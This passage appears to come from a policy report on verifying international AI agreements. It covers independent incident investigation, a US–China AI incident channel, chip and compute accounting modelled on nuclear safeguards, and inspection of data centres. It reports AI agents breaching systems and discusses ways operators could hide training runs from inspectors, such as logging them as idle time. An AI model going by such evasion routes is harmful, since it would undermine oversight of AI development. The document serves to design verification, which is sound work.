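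Aviation has the most developed rules for investigation. An inquiry under Annex 13 is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. They normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days. In the United States, courts may not admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in claims for damages. Police and prosecutors can still run their own inquiries. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board studied the causes while a separate international team gathered evidence for a trial.

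Australia should copy this separation of blame-free and criminal inquiries. Its taskforce was asking both what officials could learn and whether anyone had committed an offence, and the government is now considering a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. An engineer who fears prosecution will say less about why an alarm was off. A company could use a blame-free inquiry to avoid punishment, so the criminal inquiry should continue, using its own evidence.

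States that take part in the same inquiry may still disagree about its findings. When an EgyptAir plane crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board to lead the investigation. The board concluded that the co-pilot's actions had brought the plane down, though it did not determine why he acted as he did. Egypt rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault. But both countries had worked from the same flight recorders, so outsiders could compare their arguments.

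AI lacks aviation's simple rule about who leads an investigation, because the evidence lies in two countries. In the Medicare case, Australia had the portal's records and OpenAI had the agent's.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" for AI. Both texts also mention a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to strengthen crisis communication between their armed forces.

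The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents but left its details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it had no starting date, no definition of an incident and no list of what each side would share. In mid-November, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating and that the two countries mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

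The definition of an incident will determine how often the channel is used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have qualified under Triolo's definition but not Chan's. Given that OpenAI alone has notified over 100 organisations, Triolo's definition could produce a steady stream of minor notices. That may help, because officials who exchange routine messages every month will know how to use the channel in an emergency.

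Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no explanation of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives no way of checking this. Neither account mentions an opening date for the incident channel.

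If the channel opens and American AI agents get into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could call Beijing to say it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The call would have some value because it would arrive before China had drawn its own conclusions. But an attacker would make the same call, so Beijing would also want evidence.

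### What companies have to tell their governments

Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that neither government reliably gets the information it would need to pass on. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator by any deadline. Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on reporting mechanisms but is not itself a regulator.

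Some states have filled part of the gap. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. But it covers loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, so it probably didn't cover the Medicare breach. Australia would have benefited more from a broad duty to report within 15 days than from a narrow duty to report within an hour.

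China's government has far more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe its oversight as scattered among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. China's leading models are often open, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer may have nothing to report if someone else's copy attacks a hospital.

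Triolo concludes that both countries must first make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. A complete system probably does need these steps, but the governments could start sooner by sharing the incidents they already hear about, as long as each understands that a lack of reports from the other doesn't mean there were no incidents.

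### When two states dispute the cause

Most incident reporting suits national agencies. Their contact points can exchange notices as response teams and nuclear authorities do, and the pilot scheme that Singapore's prime minister suggested in October would be a sensible start. National agencies can also handle most investigations. Australia and the United States, for example, could study a breach together because both mainly want to prevent another.

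The case for independent incident investigators is strongest when rival states dispute what happened. The state whose AI agents broke into the other's systems has an obvious reason to call an attack an accident, and its companies hold the records that would settle the matter. It also has secrets to protect, while the victim may be deciding within days whether to retaliate. Neither side's national agency would convince the other. The work needs only a few independent staff, with access to one company's records of the incident.

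Aviation offers a precedent here too. In May 2021 Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk by falsely reporting a bomb on board, then arrested a journalist who was on the flight. ICAO's council sent the matter to an international fact-finding team. Belarus did not hand over everything the team asked for, and in its first report the team could not determine who was behind the threat. The team later obtained recordings and testimony from the air traffic controller, and in July 2022 it attributed the plot to senior Belarusian officials.

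One objection is that the United States and China might well refuse to admit international inspectors. Even a friendly government could hesitate to let foreigners read a frontier developer's internal records, and the American position on global rules leaves little hope that inspectors will soon have a standing right of entry.

An innocent state has a good reason to admit investigators, since it wants its rival to believe it. A refusal can also affect what the rival believes. Suppose the rival, which was harmed by the incident, thinks there is a 30% chance that it was an attack. If innocent states would admit investigators 80% of the time and guilty ones 20%, a refusal should raise that estimate to about 63%. If innocent states would admit them only 30% of the time, because they fear for their secrets, a refusal should raise it to just 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the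 terms of access matter. If limits on access protected their secrets, innocent states would agree more often, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

The two governments could settle those terms in advance. They might agree on a short list of investigators from countries that both tolerate, such as Singapore, limit them to the agents' records and the servers involved, and let either side call them in. Such an arrangement seems more achievable than a treaty, though still unlikely soon. If a state still refuses access, investigators can work from evidence on the victim's side. That could show what the agents did, but probably not whether anyone had told the agents to do it.

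| Task | Placement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The developer, using monitoring that national law requires and the national agency checks | Strangers run an open model; the victims' own security teams then have to detect the incident |
| Notifying | The developer warns the victim directly and copies in both countries' contact points | A government stops its companies from warning foreigners |
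| Classifying | A network body with a shared severity scale | Penalties depend on the rating, which gives states a reason to dispute it |
| Circulating lessons | A small secretariat, with markings that control who may read what | The details would help an attacker; only agencies that can protect them should then receive them |
| Investigating most incidents | Independent national investigators, separate from the police, with the affected state taking part | The affected state doubts the investigators and means to act on the result |
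| Investigating a disputed incident between rivals | Independent international staff whom either state can call in | The rivals trust a joint team of their own agencies |

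## Counting chips and computing power

A state can keep a training run out of its regulator's files, but the run still needs thousands of specialised chips that someone has to make, ship and install. With a verifiable record of those chips, governments can estimate who could train a frontier model, even if they never see the model. They can also check whether a developer could have crossed the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, instead of relying on the developer's word.

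Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips scatter once they leave the factory, so a full account would have an entry each time someone makes, sells, installs, moves or retires a chip, and a separate record of the large training runs done on them.

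The account must also specify which unit of hardware it counts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI chip sits on a circuit board, several boards go into a server, and linked servers form a cluster inside a data centre. A list of serial numbers could reveal that someone had removed a server, which a list of data centres would not.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An auditor has to count the physical chips before converting. If an owner secretly replaces new chips with old ones, the number of chips in the racks stays the same even though much of the computing power has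 been moved elsewhere.

### What outsiders can already count

Most of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates deliveries from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. The top of each range is usually about twice the bottom. The estimates include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed, and do not subtract retired chips.

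Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the largest developers use, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

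Satellite images give an independent check. An AI data centre has large cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But the researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside to count.

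By 30 November 2026, Epoch AI had mapped 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Most of the sites are in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Early in November, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 45% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 78%.

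The number of sites an account has to cover depends on the size of the smallest site that matters. The counts for smaller sites in the table below come from Pilz and Heim's 2023 study of the data centre industry, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. These counts include data centres of every kind and are probably too low.

| Power for computing | H100s it could run | Number of sites worldwide | Can outsiders find one that nobody is hiding? |
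|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | About 100,000 | Most of the 99 on Epoch AI's list are around this size or larger | Usually |
| 10 MW | About 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 above this size | Mostly, by satellite |
| 1 MW | About 1,000 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above this size | Rarely; the cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 0.1 MW | About 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size | Hardly ever; it fits in a 12-metre container |

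A fixed size limit also becomes outdated quickly. The largest known site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 5% of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Licences, smuggling and rented chips

Governments hold some records that researchers lack. Under an American rule released on 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to American-owned users there are exempt if a monthly report names the parties, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports would make a good start on a purchase ledger, but the US government holds them, and the importing countries can't necessarily see them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, who has asked the US for a list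 of buyers, told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The requirement will cover only chips under American export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Officials could not work out the number of chips from electricity use alone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000 watts, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. Seven megawatts could therefore mean 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, before allowing for idle chips and cooling.

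Smuggling accounts for a large part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000. Customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Shipping goods through a third port can cause an innocent mismatch, but a difference this large is reason to check the shipping documents.

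Renting chips may not break any rule, and rented chips are harder to attribute to a user. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on servers in Johor without importing anything. The US Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule reverses this for data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of capacity, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. An operator that only rents out floor space and power may not know who is using the machines.

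ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips to estimate a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is precise enough for an argument about industrial policy, but not to determine whether China was complying with a treaty limit of three million.

### How nuclear accounting divides the work

Since the 1970s, governments have divided the similar job of accounting for nuclear material between three levels. Accounting starts with the operator, such as a company that makes reactor fuel. The operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each part of the plant. About once a year, it also takes an inventory that lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material there (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

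The state runs a national accounting system on top of this. Its nuclear authority sets the rules for measurement and record-keeping and checks the operators' books. It reports inventory changes to the IAEA every month, and sends the full inventory and a balance after each stocktaking.

IAEA staff then compare the reports with the operator's books and count or measure a sample of the material themselves. They also match one country's reported exports against another's reported imports. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. The agency draws on what states declare, what its inspectors find, and other information such as satellite images and news reports, so a false entry has to be consistent with all of it to go unnoticed.

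The balance itself is simple:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures and losses − closing stock

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, sends 500 elsewhere and scraps 300. It should have 11,200. If the operator counts 11,080, then 120 are missing, and somebody has to explain where they went.

This arrangement keeps the international staff small relative to the industry, because companies and national authorities do nearly all the bookkeeping. The IAEA also never has to trust the national authority completely, because even a dishonest authority has to report figures that inspectors can test. When the authority is competent, inspectors find few errors and can concentrate on difficult cases.

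### What Euratom adds

The European Union has a regional layer between the state and the IAEA. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, operators of civil nuclear plants send their accounts directly to the European Commission instead of through their own governments, and the Commission passes them on to the IAEA. The Commission employs inspectors who can enter the plants, and it can penalise a company, in serious cases by taking away its nuclear material. Since the early 1990s the Commission and the IAEA have shared equipment and much of the inspection work to avoid duplication.

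Small countries benefit because they don't each need a complete accounting authority. The system also makes it harder for a government to adjust its own companies' figures, because the government doesn't handle them. Euratom even covers civil material in France, which has nuclear weapons.

But outsiders have never accepted Euratom as a substitute for the IAEA. When governments negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would in effect be inspecting itself. Under the eventual agreement, the IAEA would use Euratom's work but reach its own conclusions.

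The EU could set up a similar account for chips, but Southeast Asia might gain more from one. Smuggled chips often pass through a shell company in Malaysia or another third country. A regional office that saw both Singapore's and Malaysia's records would notice when servers left one country and never arrived in the other. The office wouldn't do much to build trust between the United States and China, because they are not going to join the same regional system.

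### Where chips differ from uranium

Each step has an obvious equivalent. Data centre operators would list their chips, a national agency would combine the lists and report transfers, and independent staff would check a sample. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate items with serial numbers and the records ought to balance exactly. A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error can be out by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

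The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker in other ways. Factories make AI chips by the millions, and nobody kept a common register of those already sold. Nuclear material has to be present where someone uses it, whereas a chip can be in one country, its owner in another and its user in a third. A list of chips by location therefore also needs to include the customers who use them, and operators would have to verify those customers' identities.

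Chips also leave no lasting physical trace. Inspectors can wipe a surface in a nuclear plant and find uranium particles years after work there has ended. But if a company trains a model in a rented hall and then removes the servers, a later visitor would find only the empty hall and its cooling system. The electricity bill might help show that the hall had been used for computing, but not what the machines had computed.

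Finally, no fixed amount of compute corresponds to the eight kilograms. As algorithms improve, an account that is detailed enough today may leave out dangerous projects in a few years.

### Checking 300 servers out of 10,000

Independent staff don't need to inspect every server. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 servers and 1% of them, or 100, are missing. If an inspector picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that it is where it should be. For n servers, the chance that all of them are there is about 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, the inspector needs

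0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

About 300 checks are therefore enough, or 3% of the total. With 100 checks the chance is 63%, and 99% would take about 460.

The same 300 checks would be enough for a list of a million servers if 1% were missing, but that 1% would be 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips if each holds eight. Negotiators would probably care about the number missing, not the percentage. If 100 of the million servers were missing, inspectors would have to check nearly 30,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing. Those 100 servers would contain 800 chips, slightly more than the limit in the American rule on rented capacity. At the speed and efficiency of the chips in the earlier example, they would take about a year to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold.

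Honest mistakes make the result harder to interpret. If 0.5% of an operator's entries are wrong because a technician replaced a faulty server and forgot to update the list, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. A single discrepancy would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. The operator needs time to explain it, and the inspectors need a rule for when to enlarge the sample.

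The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose which servers to check and that the operator can't fill a gap with a machine borrowed from another site. Checking serial numbers and inspecting several sites on the same day help guard against such borrowing.

### The site that is not on the list

The main limit on compute accounting is that checking declared servers can't reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors could find all 10,000 declared servers in place and still not know about a second building that the operator or the state left off the list.

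Production totals from chipmakers can narrow the gap. If chipmakers report everything they produce, an accountant can subtract the chips that operators declare and those that owners have scrapped to find how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that 15.7 million out of 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. (They write of chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents.) Another 1.12 million belong to owners in China, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

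A million H100-equivalents is a very loose limit. An error of just 1% in a total of 20 million is 200,000, as many as the largest known data centre had in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 its researchers found they had overstated the total by about 5%, equivalent to about a million H100s, mainly because they had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category. It was an ordinary spreadsheet mistake, and they corrected it promptly.

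Large data centres are easier to find directly than small ones. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that. None of these sites was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the upper end of that range could do 10^26 operations in about a month.

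Chip sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's AI compute. If that growth continued, a register of new chips that opened in 2027 would cover most of the total by 2029, even if nobody ever found the older ones. But there would still be enough older chips to train a dangerous model.

### Registries, location checks and workload records

Yonadav Shavit set out much of the technical agenda in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and that developers keep enough records for an inspector to verify how the model was trained. Officials would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a large untracked stock. Later researchers have mostly developed these ideas separately, and the ideas are at very different stages.

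A chip registry is the measure closest to ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Krawec gives a detailed hardware inventory a low feasibility rating, because there is no international authority to demand one. Both assessments are reasonable, because a government could pass a registration law and build the database fairly quickly, but that wouldn't give other governments a right to see the entries.

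Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are, but they differ on who should keep it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international body. Inspectors appointed by either that body or national regulators would carry out regular and surprise audits. Reporting to one place would make the totals easier to check. But the body would also hold the locations of everyone's most valuable computing sites, and a single leak would expose all of them.

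An agency can use location checks to find out whether a registered chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy, and a smuggler can avoid the check by leaving the chip offline.

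The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require chipmakers to know where their chips are. They could use site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), and a Washington research centre found that signals would be the cheapest. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own location software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

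The software is a real improvement for export control, but it would be hard to base an international account on it because it is an American company's product and serves American audits. China's government is unlikely to allow it in its own data centres, and it would not cover Huawei's chips.

Workload records are the hardest part. They would show what the chips had computed, including any training run above the threshold. An inspector could rerun a short segment of a declared run and compare the results, or compare the operator's logs with measurements of power use and network traffic. The account would then have to cover how every chip was used over time as well as where it was.

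The records must be precise enough to reveal a hidden training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its logs leave 20% of those hours unexplained, the missing time is enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold. Data centres typically average only 60–80% of their maximum power draw, partly because machines stand idle. An operator could therefore record a hidden run as idle time, and anyone checking would need trustworthy power readings to tell the difference.

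Researchers have several designs for such measurements, including devices that inspectors would add to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think strict monitoring would be technically sufficient at known sites, with a complete shutdown as a last resort, but they acknowledge that some components remain unsolved. An agreement could include a registry now. Location checks would suit a pilot, and workload records need more testing before rivals rely on them for their security.

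### Who should keep the accounts?

National agencies should keep the accounts of chips and computing power, since they can require companies to register and can protect the entries. They can also use the data for their own purposes, such as planning the electricity supply and taxing imports. In November the United States and nine partners promised to work together against AI technology smuggling. VOA's report of their declaration mentions no shared count of chips, but a natural next step would be to compare each country's export records with its partners' import records, which a small secretariat could do.

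Independent staff become necessary when a rival relies on a country's chip total. A state that has agreed to a limit gains from leaving chips off its list, and other governments can't tell whether it has done so from estimates that span a factor of two. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. One possible answer is to follow the nuclear model, in which each country keeps its own accounts and an outside team tests them. That team would need access to production records as well as data centres, and its members would need to come from neither country.

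| Task | Placement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording chips made, sold, installed, moved and retired | Chipmakers and data centre operators, under national law | Chips confirm their own identity and location reliably enough to replace some of the paperwork |
| Keeping the account | National agencies, or a regional body for countries that want to share one | A state lacks the staff, or its neighbours suspect that it adjusts its companies' figures |
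| Matching transfers between countries | A small secretariat in a network body | States refuse to share customers' names; the secretariat could then match coded entries |
| Recording large training runs | Developers, with the national agency checking a sample | Rivals agree to limit training; independent staff would then need to check the records |
| Checking declared totals | The national agency for domestic purposes; independent international staff where rivals rely on the totals | The rivals trust a joint team of their own agencies |
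| Looking for undeclared sites | Production totals and satellite images first, then people with a right of entry | The compute needed for a dangerous model falls so far that small sites matter; no known method would then be reliable |

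## Inspecting laboratories and data centres

Even if every chip is accounted for, the servers may be running undeclared workloads. To detect this, inspectors have to visit the site, ask for records, question the staff and perhaps repeat part of the computation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now at data centres, chip factories and storage sites. The main limit is labour, because the machines run all year and an inspection team stays for only a few days. The paper also cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The scale's designers consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could start with cooperative companies soon, but a state that needs assurance about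 a determined rival would have to wait for better tools.

### What an inspector would check

Inspectors would check the hardware against the chip account by reading serial numbers from a random sample of servers. They should also look at how the servers are connected, because chips on one fast network can train a large model much more easily than the same number in separate halls.

They would then check whether the cluster is running the declared workload. If an operator declares that a cluster only answers customers' questions, its activity should usually rise and fall over the day, whereas a training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. For a declared training run, inspectors could pick one of the saved snapshots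 Shavit proposed and ask the operator to repeat a short stretch of training from it while they watch.

An inspector learns more by testing a safeguard than by reading the policy that describes it. If the agreement requires an alarm that goes off when an AI agent leaves its test environment, the inspector can ask the company to stage a harmless breach and time how long the staff take to respond.

Interviews help show whether records have been falsified. An inspector might ask three engineers separately what a cluster was doing in the second week of March and what broke, then compare their answers with the rota and the fault log. People misremember dates, so a single mismatch should lead to a request for more records, not an accusation. Employees will say more if no manager is in the room and the law protects them afterwards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes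 secure channels, some anonymous, for whistleblowers to report secret AI projects.

Developers often rent servers abroad, so inspectors who could enter only data centres might see that 50,000 chips were in use but find nobody there who could explain why. The agreement therefore has to cover laboratories as well, and inspections may need the consent of both the country where the 
developer is based and the country where the servers are.

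### How far nuclear inspectors can go

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, provides for routine inspections to check the state's accounts of its nuclear material. If the state agrees, inspectors can also leave seals and monitoring equipment behind.

Governments limited the access they gave nuclear inspectors. On a routine visit, inspectors can enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the inspection agency have agreed in advance. The agency has to keep its visits to the necessary minimum, and a plant with very little material gets at most one a year. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse each inspector the agency proposes. State officials may accompany inspectors as long as they don't delay them. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and have to ask the operator to do it. Under the same rule in a data centre, the operator's staff would type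 the commands, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether the output was genuine.

The IAEA gives a week's notice of most routine visits, or 24 hours for plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It may also make some randomly chosen visits without notice. If it finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection of other places, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

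Iraq exposed a more basic weakness, because years of visits to its declared sites had not revealed its secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and it was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that binds a state once it is in force there. By March 2023, 141 states had one in force, according to the IAEA.

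The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", which they can use to confirm that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in its declarations, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains. They can also visit research sites that hold no nuclear material and factories that make sensitive equipment, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. With 24 hours' notice, the agency can ask to visit a place that the state has never declared, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes. But it has to be selective, because the protocol forbids it to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically" (quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*).

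| Power | Where inspectors may go | Usual notice | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Agreed points in declared plants, and the plants' records | A week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material | Sampled servers and logs at a registered data centre |
| Short-notice access under the Additional Protocol | Any building on a declared nuclear site | 24 hours, or two hours during another inspection there | Any room on a registered site |
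| Wider access under the Additional Protocol | Research sites, equipment factories and places the state has not declared | 24 hours | Research laboratories, chip factories and unregistered buildings |

For AI, 24 hours' notice would be adequate for some checks and useless for others. A data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Removing them at 100 an hour would take more than five days. But an operator can stop a computation within minutes, so to check workloads, inspectors would need tamper-resistant records made before the notice arrived, either by the chips themselves or by devices attached to them. Inspectors would then visit mainly to collect the records and confirm that nobody had interfered with the devices.

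### The Saudi bargain

In November 2026, the IAEA's board approved a text on inspections in Saudi Arabia that illustrates how governments bargain over access. The text accompanies a planned nuclear cooperation deal with the United States, which American lawmakers have yet to approve. Saudi Arabia has signed a standard safeguards agreement but not the Additional Protocol.

Under the new text, inspectors may go to any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on such a site. They get no corresponding right to visit undeclared sites, according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Saudi Arabia thus accepted the protocol's notice periods but not its access to undeclared sites. It also promised to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel only on covered sites. To check that promise, inspectors would have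 to look at other sites, which the text does not let them do.

The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the outcome "very satisfactory" for this agreement, while acknowledging that the protocol provides more access. He may well be right that short-notice visits to declared sites are a good result with a country whose nuclear programme is still small. But he is also running for UN secretary-general, and needs the United States at least to acquiesce. The head of an independent inspectorate can therefore still need a government's favour, though this doesn't show that Grossi shaded his judgement.

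Governments could make a similar bargain over AI, trading chips for access. A country that wants to import 100,000 advanced chips might accept two-hour visits to the halls where it installs them. The exporter could stop deliveries if the visits stopped. This would work less well with China, which makes some of its own chips, and not at all with the United States. Negotiators might also give up access to undeclared sites first, as they did in the earlier bargain, and a chip account covers those sites worst.

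### Managed access and the inspection nobody requests

Managed access makes inspection tolerable to the host by letting it hide what inspectors do not need to see. The IAEA must arrange managed access when a state asks for it and protect the state's confidential information, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

Before inspectors visit a site in the United States, the IAEA gives the government at least 24 hours' notice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notifies the site in writing. The site then identifies any military technology or national security information it holds, and can ask for a government advance team to help. The U.S. Code requires a separate notice for each visit and generally excludes financial information from inspections. Applying that exclusion to AI would deprive inspectors of useful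 evidence, because a cloud company's bills show who used how many chips and for how long.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, and the convention's inspection rules let a host remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and restrict inspectors to a random selection of buildings. These measures leave plenty to inspect at a chemical plant, since the pipes and tanks are still there, but logging off the computers at a data centre would leave inspectors with only the hardware to examine.

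AI inspectors would need a form of managed access that lets them check a specific fact without seeing the material behind it. Britain and Norway worked on such a method for nuclear warheads in a project that began in 2007. Their instrument measured the radiation from an object and showed a green or red light, so the inspector learned whether the object matched the declaration but not how it was built. A similar instrument for AI might show whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without revealing the model or the data. The main difficulty is that both sides would have to trust the instrument.

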